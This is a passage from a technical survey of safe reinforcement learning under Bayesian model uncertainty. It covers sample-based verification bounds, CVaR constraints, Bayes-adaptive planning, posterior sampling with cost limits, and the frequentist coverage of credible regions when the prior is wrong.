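The third step is simple for a policy that somebody fixed before drawing the samples. If its violating share is more than $\varepsilon$, each sample satisfies the budget with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so all $N$ do with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Making this at most $\beta$ requires

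$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, the test needs 90 samples from the posterior. If the policy stays within budget in all of them, we can be 99% confident that models where it exceeds the budget have at most 5% of the posterior probability. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes 180 samples, and lowering the share to 1% at 99% confidence takes 459. These numbers don't depend on the number of states. The confidence level accounts only for randomness in sampling from the posterior, so more samples can bring it arbitrarily close to 100% but can't correct a wrong posterior.

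Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, apply this reasoning to models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters such as wind speed. They sample the parameters from an unknown distribution, and the same mathematics applies if that distribution is a posterior. They can report the worst value found in the samples instead of fixing a limit. With 100 samples, there is 99% confidence that a newly sampled model will do no worse than that value with probability at least 95.5%.

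Their main example is a drone with 900 uncertain parameters and about 10,000 states. From 5,000 sampled weather conditions, they conclude with 99.99% confidence that on at least 90.6% of days, some policy reaches the target safely with at least 90% probability. That policy can differ from day to day. They compute a separate policy for each sampled model and assume that the drone observes the day's parameters before choosing one, whereas a learner that doesn't know its kernel has to commit to a single policy.

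### Why optimizing on the samples weakens the bound

The figure of 90 samples is too low if the planner used those samples to choose the policy. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate policies, and each exceeds the budget on an independent 10% of the posterior. A given policy stays within budget on all 90 samples with probability $0.9^{90}$, or about 1 in 13,000. But the chance that at least one policy does so is 53%, and an optimizer will pick that policy if its return looks best. Even a problem with 14 states and two actions per state has 16,384 deterministic policies.

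The correction depends on how many samples actually determined the result. A support constraint is a sample whose removal would change the solution. Suppose there are $k$ of them, and that solving the problem with those $k$ alone gives the same policy. The other $N-k$ samples then serve as a fair test of that policy. Since nobody knows beforehand which $k$ samples will matter, a union bound has to cover all $\binom{N}{k}$ possible groups, and a further factor of $N$ allows the planner to count $k$ afterwards. With confidence $1-\beta$, the violating share is then at most

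$$\varepsilon(k)=1-\left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

For $N=200$ and $\beta=10^{-5}$, the bound is 18% with five support constraints and 36% with twenty, compared with 5.6% for a policy fixed in advance.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, used a sharper bound of this kind to certify a single policy for all sampled models. Their method repeatedly finds the sampled model in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. They too used 200 samples and $\beta=10^{-5}$. For the problems the method finished, the bound on the violating share ranged from 15% to 52%, except for one where it was 100% and so guaranteed nothing. The approach of Badings and colleagues has only one support constraint, the worst sampled value, and its bound was 5.6% throughout.

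The smaller number does not mean that the learner is safer. On the drone problem with uniform winds, Rickard and colleagues applied policies computed for one sampled model to another, as would happen if the drone could not observe the wind. These policies fell short of their stated success probability in 75% of cases. The single policy fell short of its own in about 9% of cases, well within its bound of 24.5%, but its stated success probability was also lower, at 0.195 compared with 0.301.

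A planner can avoid the correction by testing the policy on samples it did not use for training. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, trained on 300 models and tested on another 300. On five of six benchmarks, this bounded the risk of falling below the promised performance by 2.7% at 99% confidence, and the observed risk was 0.2% to 0.5%. The simple formula would give a bound of 1.5%, but theirs was higher because they estimated each test model from recorded trajectories and had to allow for errors in those estimates.

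When the models come from a posterior, separate test samples are the obvious choice, because drawing them takes only computing time. If a policy exceeds the cost limit in 400 of 10,000 fresh samples, then with 99% confidence it exceeds the limit in less than 5% of the posterior, however the planner found it. Each revised policy needs new samples, because a designer who adjusts the policy after a failure and retests it on the same samples is optimizing on them.

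Using test samples does not make the second step less cautious, because the policy must still meet the budget in every training sample. With one support constraint, the policy exceeds the budget in about $1/(N+1)$ of models on average, or 1.1% for 90 samples, although the bound allows 5%. More samples make the policy stricter. Badings and colleagues found that the worst value rose, on average, when they went from 1,000 samples to 10,000. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), which uses neural networks, also takes the largest cost among its sampled models. Schnitzer and colleagues relax the worst-case requirement by allowing some models to be ignored. Ignoring the 5 worst of 300 test models can raise the guaranteed performance, but it also raises the bound on the risk to 5.2%.

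### CVaR as a substitute

A planner can avoid choosing which samples to give up by limiting the conditional value at risk instead. For a cost, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average over the most expensive share $\alpha$ of the posterior, and it has a convenient formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-t)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(X-t)^+$ is the amount by which $X$ exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. The average of the worst 5% is at least as high as the 95th percentile. So if $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}[J_c(\pi,P)]\le d$, the 95% chance constraint holds too, and the costs beyond the percentile also count.

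This protection makes the constraint stricter. For the action that had not failed in 20 trials, the 95th percentile of the failure probability was 0.133, while the CVaR is 0.172. Meeting the budget of 0.10 takes 28 trials without a failure under the chance constraint and 37 under CVaR. For a normal posterior, CVaR raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.063 standard deviations. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.125 would bring the margin back to about 1.645, but that value relies on the posterior being normal.

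CVaR also connects the two families of methods. Let $\xi(P)\ge0$ be a factor that raises or lowers the posterior weight of each kernel, with $\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$ so that the weights still add up to one. Suppose no factor may exceed $1/\alpha$. Then for any number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi X]=t+\mathbb{E}[\xi(X-t)]\le t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-t)^+\big].$$

Minimizing the right side over $t$ shows that no reweighting can give an average above $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. One reweighting attains it, by multiplying the most expensive share $\alpha$ by $1/\alpha$ and everything else by zero. Therefore

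$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\xi}\big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi X]:\;0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\big\}.$$

This is the dual form of CVaR. Each permitted $\xi$ turns the posterior into another distribution $Q$ over kernels, so the Bayesian constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J_c(\pi,P)]\le d$ is identical to

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}[J_c(\pi,P)]\le d\quad\text{for every }Q\text{ that gives no set of kernels more than }\tfrac1\alpha\text{ times its posterior probability.}$$

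This is a distributionally robust constraint whose ambiguity set is centred on the posterior, and $\alpha$ controls the set's size. With $\alpha=1$, the set contains only the posterior, which gives the averaged limit. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the constraint approaches the worst case over all kernels that are possible under the posterior. In the example with two models, a factor of 2 is enough to put all the weight on B, so the fragile policy fails at any $\alpha$ up to one half.

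Learning that an event is true multiplies the weight of the kernels consistent with it by one over the event's probability. If that probability is at least $\alpha$, the updated distribution is still in the ambiguity set. At $\alpha=0.05$, the policy's expected cost would therefore stay within budget after the learner found out any fact about the kernel to which its posterior gave at least a 5% chance. But reweighting cannot give weight to kernels that the prior ruled out, so CVaR offers no protection against them.

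### Optimizing a risk over the posterior

CVaR is convex in the costs, but the cost under each kernel is not generally a convex function of the policy. The problem is therefore tractable only in the sense that gradient methods apply, and they may not find the best policy. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) derives the gradient from the dual form. For CVaR, its algorithm samples $r$ kernels, evaluates the policy under each, averages the gradients over the fraction of kernels with the highest costs, and takes a step that reduces the loss.

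Wang and colleagues' method covers any loss that is convex in how often the policy visits each state and action, such as the difference between a learner's behaviour and an expert's. Such losses generally have no Bellman equation, so dynamic programming can't be used. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) keeps a Bellman equation by defining risk through a posterior quantile at every step, much as the value-at-risk recursion does. Wang and colleagues apply the risk measure once, to the loss of the whole policy, so errors can offset each other across states.

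After $T$ steps, the expected size of the gradient is of order $T^{-1/2}+r^{-1/2}$, so the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help. For a fixed posterior, the policy at that point may not be the best one, but Wang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, convergence to the best policy as data accumulate.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid problem, with 50 independent data sets. With five observations per data set, a policy that minimized the average loss over the worst 10% of the posterior had a mean loss of 32.9 under the true kernel, compared with an optimum of 32.5. Minimizing the posterior mean gave 33.9, and planning with the most likely kernel gave 37.1. A distributionally robust method with a ball around the most likely kernel did no better than 35.2 at any of the three radii tested. With 50 observations per data set, the differences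 nearly vanished, and the distributionally robust method reached 32.9.

Here, caution about the kernel also improved average performance. But the comparison covers one small problem, and the robust method had no prior to supplement the data when there were only five observations. Wang and colleagues apply the risk measure to the loss they minimize, so the experiment does not test whether a policy stays within a separate cost limit.

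## What changes when the learner updates its beliefs as it acts?

The constraints so far apply to a policy that a planner chooses once, after the data have been collected. A learner that collects data as it acts can change its behaviour as the posterior narrows. The costs it incurs while exploring count against the budget, but what it learns can reduce later costs.

### Planning with the belief as part of the state

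A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the learner's belief $b$, its current posterior over kernels, to the state. From state $s$ with belief $b$, action $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,b,a)=\mathbb E_{P\sim b}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

and Bayes' rule then updates $b$ to include this transition. The transition probabilities of this larger MDP are known, so a planner can work out in advance what each action would teach it.

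Suppose a robot has to make two trips from the same starting point, each through the left or the right corridor. One of the two corridors is obstructed, with equal probability, and every trip through it ends in a collision. The constraint limits the expected number of collisions over both trips to 0.6. Any policy that ignores experience violates this limit, because each trip has an even chance of a collision and the expected total is 1. A policy that goes left and switches after a collision satisfies the limit, because it can collide only on the first trip and the expected total is 0.5.

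The limit it meets is

$$\mathbb E_{P\sim b_0}\big[J_c(\pi,P)\big]\le d,$$

where $b_0$ is the prior and $\pi$ may depend on everything the learner has observed. This is the averaged limit of the previous section, applied to a policy that learns. It averages over kernels and over the whole course of learning. If the left corridor is the obstructed one, the robot's cost is 1, well over budget, and the constraint allows this because the cost under the other kernel is 0. Choosing the first corridor by a coin flip would bring the expected cost to 0.5 under both kernels, but the averaged limit gives the planner no reason to prefer that.

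### Solving the larger problem

The larger MDP has infinitely many states, because every sequence of transitions can lead to a different belief. Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an existing Bayesian planner that computes values only at a sample of beliefs. They also track the remaining budget, which starts at $d_0=d$ and changes by

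$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

At each step a small linear program picks the best random mix of actions that the remaining budget allows.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a chain of five states where the more rewarding action costs 1 each time and sometimes slips. The learner knew the dynamics except for the probability of slipping. With a cost limit of 25, a quarter of the largest possible cost, it collected a reward of 212, compared with 239 for a planner that knew the true probability. Its average cost was 25.12, with a margin of error of 0.13. In a maze with a battery, a tighter limit made the learner wait at the charging station between tasks. They acknowledge that their approximate values can lead to violations of the cost limit.

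Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, solve one linear program instead. Its variables $y(s,b,a)$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$. Reward and cost are both linear in $y$. To keep the program finite, they use a sample of beliefs and let each update land on a sampled belief near the correct one. If there is always one within distance $\varepsilon$, the error in the optimal reward is at most

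$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(\tau(1-\gamma)+C_{\max}\big)R_{\max}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost per step, and $\tau$ is a margin by which some policy can stay below the budget. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=C_{\max}=1$ and $\tau=50$, this is about $29{,}700\,\varepsilon$. Total reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003.

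The bound also covers only reward, not the difference between the cost that the program computes and the cost that the learner incurs. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 30, the computed cost was 30.00 and the measured cost was 7.03. This error kept the learner well under the limit but reduced its reward. With the limit set to 50, the measured cost was 30.18 and the learner lost much less reward.

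On a task where the learner walks near a cliff, with one unknown slip probability and a cost limit of 30, the older method had an average cost of 54.6 and a reward of −105 after 207 minutes of computing. The linear program took 1.5 minutes and had a cost of 26.0 and a reward of 150. All the tests with finitely many states had at most five unknown parameters in the dynamics, so they provide little evidence about learning a whole transition kernel.

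### Replacing the belief with one corrected model

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid planning over beliefs. They define safety as the ability to return home. If the learner is called back at a random time, there must be a return policy that brings it home with probability at least $1-\delta$, averaged over the belief. This policy has to be the same for every kernel, because having a different way back under each kernel does not help if the learner cannot tell which one to take.

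Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof encodes a Boolean formula in the belief. Each kernel represents one assignment of true or false to the variables, and the learner can return home only under an assignment that satisfies the formula.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the belief with its mean kernel and correct for the error. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is unlocked with probability 0.8. Under the mean kernel, every push has a fresh 80% chance of success, so the learner is certain to get home. The true chance is 0.8, because a locked door stays locked. The exact correction for each state and action is

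$$\sum_{s'}\operatorname{Cov}_{P\sim b}\big[P(s'\mid s,a),\,V^P(s')\big],$$

where $V^P(s')$ is the chance of getting home from $s'$ under kernel $P$. Computing this would again require the value under every kernel. But $V^P$ is always between 0 and 1, so the correction is never lower than

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_{P\sim b}\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the mean kernel. Adding this penalty at every step gives a valid lower bound on safety, which a planner can compute from two ordinary problems: an MDP for the return and a constrained MDP for the exploration.

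For the door, the penalty is $-0.32$ per push. The corrected value $v$ satisfies $v=-0.32+0.8+0.2v$, so $v=0.6$. The method therefore overestimates the probability of failure as 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, and scored it by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. Unconstrained exploration scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a 98% chance of return raised the score to 7,680, and requiring 70% raised it to 35,975. Applying the 98% requirement to the mean kernel without the correction did as badly as having no requirement. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but too much slowed it down.

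The corrected model does not account for what the learner will discover as it acts, so the method compensates by replanning after every step. The method's guarantee is also an average over the belief, so a 90% chance of return can mean certain return under kernels with 90% of the probability and no chance of return under the rest.

### Guarding against unlucky kernels and unlucky runs

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) replace the average with the CVaR of a learning policy's total return. The worst share $\alpha$ now consists of runs rather than kernels, so it includes bad luck within a run as well as an unfavorable kernel. They prove that CVaR's dual form still applies, with an adversary that can make bad kernels, bad transitions, or both more likely, as long as it multiplies the probability of any run by at most $1/\alpha$.

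They compute a policy by searching a game tree in which the learner and this adversary alternate. In one test, a player starts with 10 units of money and may bet in six rounds without knowing the odds. Under the prior, the average chance of winning a bet is 10/11. Maximizing the expected result yields 59.4 on average, but the worst 3% of runs end with nothing. Optimizing for the worst 3% yields 10.0, because the player hardly ever bets. A first bet loses with probability 1/11, so the worst 3% of runs can consist entirely of runs that began with a loss. Optimizing for the worst fifth of runs ($\alpha=0.2$) yields 46.8 on average over all runs and 20.1 over the worst fifth, compared with 17.1 over the worst fifth when maximizing the expected result.

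Rigter and colleagues drew the true kernel of each test run from the prior, so these results were obtained with a correct prior. Their method also has no separate cost limit. CVaR could in principle limit the total cost in the same way, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with run length, which restricts the method to small problems.

### Acting on one sampled model

Posterior sampling requires much less computation. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one kernel from its posterior, plans as if that kernel were true, and updates the posterior with the transitions it observes. Given the data, the sampled kernel has the same distribution as the true one, so errors in the planned cost tend to average out. In a single episode, however, the plan may satisfy the budget under the sampled kernel but exceed it under the true one.

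*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* adds a safety margin. In episode $k$, the learner plans with the budget $d-\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. The total violation over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_c(\pi_k,P)-d\big)\Big],$$

then stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$. The reward regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy within budget, grows like $\sqrt K$. The proof assumes that every kernel the prior allows has a policy with a cost of at most $c_0<d$, and that the learner knows $c_0$, though not the policies.

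This guarantee still allows many episodes to exceed the budget, because the terms in the sum can be negative. A hundred episodes that each exceed the budget by 2 cancel against two hundred that stay 1 below it. The constant is also very large, because it depends on the number of initial episodes during which the shrinking margin may still be too wide for any policy to satisfy. That number is $80H^3S^2A/(d-c_0)^2$, or about 1.2 million for the video-streaming problem in the experiments, which has episodes of $H=10$ steps, 11 states, 2 actions, $d=5$ and $c_0=1$.

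The experiment ran for 400,000 episodes with a margin one-twentieth the size the theorem prescribes. Although a few early policies broke the limit, the running total of violations was negative for almost the entire run. The result is encouraging for the algorithm, but the theorem does not explain it.

Without the assumption about $c_0$, a sampled kernel may have no policy within budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) notes that methods based on confidence sets avoid this problem because the set very probably contains the true kernel, which does have such a policy. To cover posterior sampling, the paper's analysis has to assume that some policy stays within budget by a larger margin.

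Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that some policy satisfies the constraints with slack under the true kernel, and the learner need not know how much. When the sampled problem has no solution, the learner goes to the state it has visited least. They bound both the reward regret and the constraint violation over $T$ steps by order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, where $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect.

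While it explores in this way, the learner ignores the budget. The analysis also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover systems that can be permanently damaged. Moldovan and Abbeel object to this assumption because most physical systems would break before the exploration finished.

### How quickly should caution fade?

A cautious learner gives up reward to guard against errors in its model. These errors shrink as data accumulate, so a fixed safety margin would keep reducing reward for little benefit. Bayesian risk MDPs apply a risk measure to the posterior at every step, so the margin shrinks automatically as the posterior narrows.

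*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) derives how fast the underestimation of value shrinks with more visits under CVaR, and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* does so for quantiles. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true kernel. After $n$ visits to a state, using the 10% quantile lowers the estimated value of the next state by $1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ on average, while using CVaR, the mean of the worst 10%, lowers it by $1.75\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ on average.

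This penalty fades only in the parts of the environment the learner visits, and caution can keep it away from the others. In the six-state version of RiverSwim, a small reward is available near the start and a large one at the far end, against the current. A learner that always used the 10% quantile stayed near the start and had the highest regret of the fixed quantiles tested. In a ten-state version, learners with fixed quantiles of 10%, 30% and 50% all stayed near the start. Caution is only part of the explanation, since the 50% quantile is close to neutral about uncertainty. The learners also had no incentive to explore.

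Caution can still help early in learning. Wang and Zhou compared several levels of caution in a problem with ten options where actions had no lasting effects. The most cautious learner, which used the worst 10% of the posterior, had the lowest total regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. They then varied how often attempts to escape from a hole in Frozen Lake succeeded. Of the four levels tested, averaging over the worst 1% of the posterior worked best when 10% of attempts succeeded, and averaging over the worst 20% worked best when 80% did. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how bad a mistake is, which the learner may not know at the start.

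To prove a regret bound for full MDPs, Wang and Zhou had to add an exploration bonus, which is largest when data are scarce and so works against early caution. The 2026 paper varies the quantile instead. In planning round $k$, it uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\kappa\,\rho_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt k},\;\alpha_{\min}\Big\},$$

where $\rho_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the state-action pair relative to the average pair, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of early caution. With $\kappa=1$, a pair with an average number of visits is at the minimum quantile in round 4, at 0.47 in round 100 and at 0.90 in round 10,000. Pairs with fewer visits reach high quantiles sooner, so the learner comes to judge them optimistically and tries them.

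The regret bound contains a term of order $\kappa SA\sqrt T/(1-\gamma)^2$ for early caution and one of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^2$ for ordinary learning. With 16 states, 4 actions and $\kappa=1$, the first is eight times the second, ignoring logarithms and constants. Setting $\kappa=1/\sqrt{SA}$ makes them comparable but weakens protection at the start. These are upper bounds, so the actual regret from caution may be lower. In both versions of RiverSwim, the adaptive learner had lower regret than posterior sampling.

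Neither paper includes a cost limit, and the schedule could not be applied unchanged to a problem with one. Judging a rarely tried action by an optimistic quantile of its reward encourages useful exploration, but doing the same for cost would understate the cost of the actions the learner knows least about. A constrained learner would need to remain cautious about cost while it becomes optimistic about reward, and its cautious cost estimates could then rule out the exploration needed to correct them.

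## What is a credible region worth when the prior is wrong?

The Bayesian guarantees in the last section average over the prior. A real system has one transition kernel, which was not drawn from the learner's prior. The credible region's coverage, meaning the probability over datasets that the region contains the true kernel, is the relevant quantity for such a system.

### Exact on average over the prior

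Let $C(D)$ be a region that holds a share $1-\delta$ of the posterior for every data set $D$. If the kernel really does come from the prior, then

$$\Pr[P\in C(D)]=\mathbb E_D\big[\Pr(P\in C(D)\mid D)\big]=1-\delta.$$

This coverage guarantee holds exactly for any amount of data. But it is an average over kernels, so coverage can be poor for some kernels if it is high enough for the rest.

In the running example, an action is tested 20 times against a budget of 0.10. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability $p$ is 0.133 after no failures and rises with every failure, so it always covers $p$ below 0.133. If $p$ is just above 0.133, the bound is too low whenever none of the 20 trials fails, which happens on 5.8% of data sets, so coverage is 94.2%. Coverage never falls below about 94% for $p$ up to 0.25. It drops to zero for $p$ above 0.998, the highest possible bound,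 reached when all 20 trials fail, but that error is harmless when the budget is 0.10.

The proof in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first constructs a set of kernels that has coverage for every fixed kernel, which requires no prior. Because the data determine this set, a kernel sampled from the posterior is as likely to fall inside it as the true kernel, provided the prior is correct.

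### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

For a fixed truth, the main reassurance is a limit theorem, which Bochkina (2022) reviews in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*. Suppose the data are $n$ independent observations from a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters $\theta$, whose true value is $\theta^*$. The theorem requires that

- $\theta^*$ lies in the interior of the parameter space,
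- the log-likelihood is smooth enough to be nearly quadratic around $\theta^*$,
- the Fisher information $I$, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, is finite and invertible,
- enough data can tell $\theta^*$ from parameters further away, and
- the prior density is continuous and positive at $\theta^*$.

Then, with $\hat\theta_n$ as the maximum likelihood estimate,

$$\sup_A\Big|\Pr(\theta\in A\mid D)-\mathcal N\big(A;\hat\theta_n,\,I^{-1}/n\big)\Big|\to 0$$

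in probability. The posterior approaches a normal distribution around $\hat\theta_n$, and $\hat\theta_n$ varies around $\theta^*$ with the same covariance. A 95% credible region therefore has coverage close to 95% when $n$ is large, and the prior no longer matters.

For a transition kernel, the parameters are the next-state probabilities, and $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried a given action in a given state.

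### Why the limit is a poor guide to safety

Constraints often concern rare outcomes, whose probabilities lie near the edge of the parameter space. If an outcome is impossible, its probability is on the edge, and the limiting posterior takes a different form, as *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows. With a uniform prior and $n$ trials in which the outcome never occurs, the posterior is approximately exponential with mean $1/n$. If an outcome is rare but possible, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem applies, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

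Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show how badly the normal approximation can do. The standard 95% interval is the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. When the true failure probability is $p=0.005$, this interval has coverage of 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. After one failure in $n$ trials, the interval's upper end is about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.005 for 591 trials and just below it for 592. With 592 trials, the interval therefore misses $p$ whenever there is exactly one failure, which happens about 15% of the time.

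For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the credible interval from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), so a Bayesian interval can be a good confidence interval. But they recommend these as two-sided intervals, and they warn that one-sided ones can suffer more from skewness. Checking a cost limit requires only an upper bound. After 20 clean trials, the one-sided 95% bound from the Jeffreys prior is about 0.090, so the action passes. If $p$ is just above 0.090, this bound has only 85% coverage.

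The rarer an outcome is, the more trials are needed to estimate its probability $p$ with a given relative accuracy. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) shows that, for a large class of priors, the relative error of the posterior mean is probably small once the expected number of occurrences in $n$ trials, $np$, exceeds a constant, and that no weaker condition on the sample size is enough. With a uniform prior, 250 expected occurrences are enough for a relative error below 20% with probability at least 80%. For $p=0.001$, that means 250,000 trials. The constant is larger for stronger priors. If the prior density near zero falls off as fast as $e^{-1/p}$, no constant works, and the required number of trials grows with the square of $1/p$.

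A reinforcement learner also collects data unevenly. For a state-action pair it has never visited, the posterior equals the prior, so the credible region's coverage is either 0 or 100%. If the prior is too optimistic about an action, the learner tends to try it and correct the error after some failures. The learner may never correct a pessimistic error because it avoids the action.

Methods without a prior have a related difficulty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exact binomial intervals can never rule out a transition, however often it has failed to occur. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, for some known $p_{\min}$. If the lower bounds for the observed transitions sum to more than $1-p_{\min}$, any other transition would have probability below $p_{\min}$ and can be ruled out.

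Finally, all the regions have to hold at once. The theorem controls the absolute error in posterior probabilities, and an error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a single 95% region. But for 250 state-action pairs to hold together at 95%, each region may fail only 0.02% of the time, and the same error is 25 times that allowance. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (Yano and Kato, 2018) bounds the finite-sample coverage error for linear regression. The bound grows with the number of parameters and with how much the prior density varies near the truth. The paper's normal approximation needs $n$ to be large compared with the square of the number of parameters. A kernel with 50 states and 5 actions has 12,250 free parameters, which gives a square of about 150 million. This figure is only a rough indication, because transition counts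 are not a regression.

### The running example with an optimistic prior

Suppose the designer has experience with safer machines and chooses a Beta(1,99) prior, which has a mean of 1%. This prior is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 98 imaginary clean trials. After 20 real clean trials, the 95% upper bound is 0.025.

| True $p$ | Coverage, uniform prior | Coverage, Beta(1,99) prior |
|---|---|---|
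| 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.135 | 94.5% | 0.01% |

At $p=0.12$, the bound covers the true value only if at least 9 of the 20 trials fail. Yet coverage averaged over the Beta(1,99) prior is exactly 95%. 92% of the prior probability is on values below 0.025, where coverage is 100%, and coverage averages 40% over the other 8%.

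The effect on decisions is just as large. With this prior, the posterior probability that the action is within budget is still 96% after six failures in 20 trials. The learner therefore approves an action with failure probability $p=0.12$ on 99% of data sets, and one with $p=0.3$ on 61%. With a uniform prior, it would never approve an action after 20 trials.

More data help, but slowly. The imaginary trials lower the estimate by about $98p/n$, while the posterior standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p=0.12$, this shift is about $36/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which is still 0.36 after 10,000 trials. Coverage at this $p$ is 9% after 100 trials, 73% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. Reaching 94% takes more than 100,000 trials.

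The learner's decisions recover from a wrong prior much sooner than coverage does, because the learner only has to place $p$ on the correct side of the budget. After 500 trials, it approves the action with $p=0.12$ on 4% of data sets. It still approves an action with $p$ just above 0.10 on 36% of them, but that action barely exceeds the budget.

A designer can end up with such a prior by accident, because a prior that is uniform over distributions on many states favors a low probability for any one state. Suppose an action has 50 possible next states, one of which is a failure, and the prior is a uniform Dirichlet. The failure probability $p$ then has a Beta(1,49) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen 48 trials without a failure. After 20 real trials without a failure, the learner is 99.9% sure that the action is within budget. If the true value is $p=0.12$, the learner's upper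 bound after 20 trials is at or above $p$ in only 21% of repeated experiments.

### How far an average guarantee carries over

A slightly wrong prior does limited damage on average. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) studies a learner that meets its error limit $\delta$ on average over a training prior and then faces tasks drawn from a different prior. The learner's success rate on each task stays the same, but the average now weights tasks by the new prior. So if no set of tasks becomes more than $M$ times as likely, the average failure rate is at most $M\delta$. For a 95% guarantee, this bound reaches 1 at $M=20$ and is then useless. The Beta(1,99) prior gives values above 0.12 a probability of about three in a million, so if even 1% of actions are actually that bad, $M$ exceeds 3,000.

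Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the loss of reward instead. They consider Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling that draws a new sample at each step. Over $H$ steps, using a wrong prior changes its expected total reward by at most

$$2H^2\,B\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where $B$ bounds the difference between the best and worst action and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. They prove that this bound is tight in the worst case, up to constants. With 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.01 can change the total by at most 2 out of 10, and at a distance of 0.05 the bound is vacuous. The distance between the uniform and Beta(1,99) priors is 0.94.

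The result supports using a nearly correct prior when the goal is to maximize average reward. It doesn't support using one in the same way when the goal is to stay within a cost limit, because a prior can be close to the correct one and still miss a rare kind of system in which the learner exceeds the limit every time.

### When the model class is wrong

So far, the learner has considered the true system possible, and enough data would eventually have corrected the prior. If the model class doesn't contain the true system, the posterior still narrows with more data, but around the parameter $\theta^*$ whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

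Its width is generally wrong too. Let $Y$ be the whole data set, and let

$$D=-\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2\log p(Y\mid\theta^*)\big],\qquad V=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(Y\mid\theta^*)\,\nabla\log p(Y\mid\theta^*)^\top\big],$$

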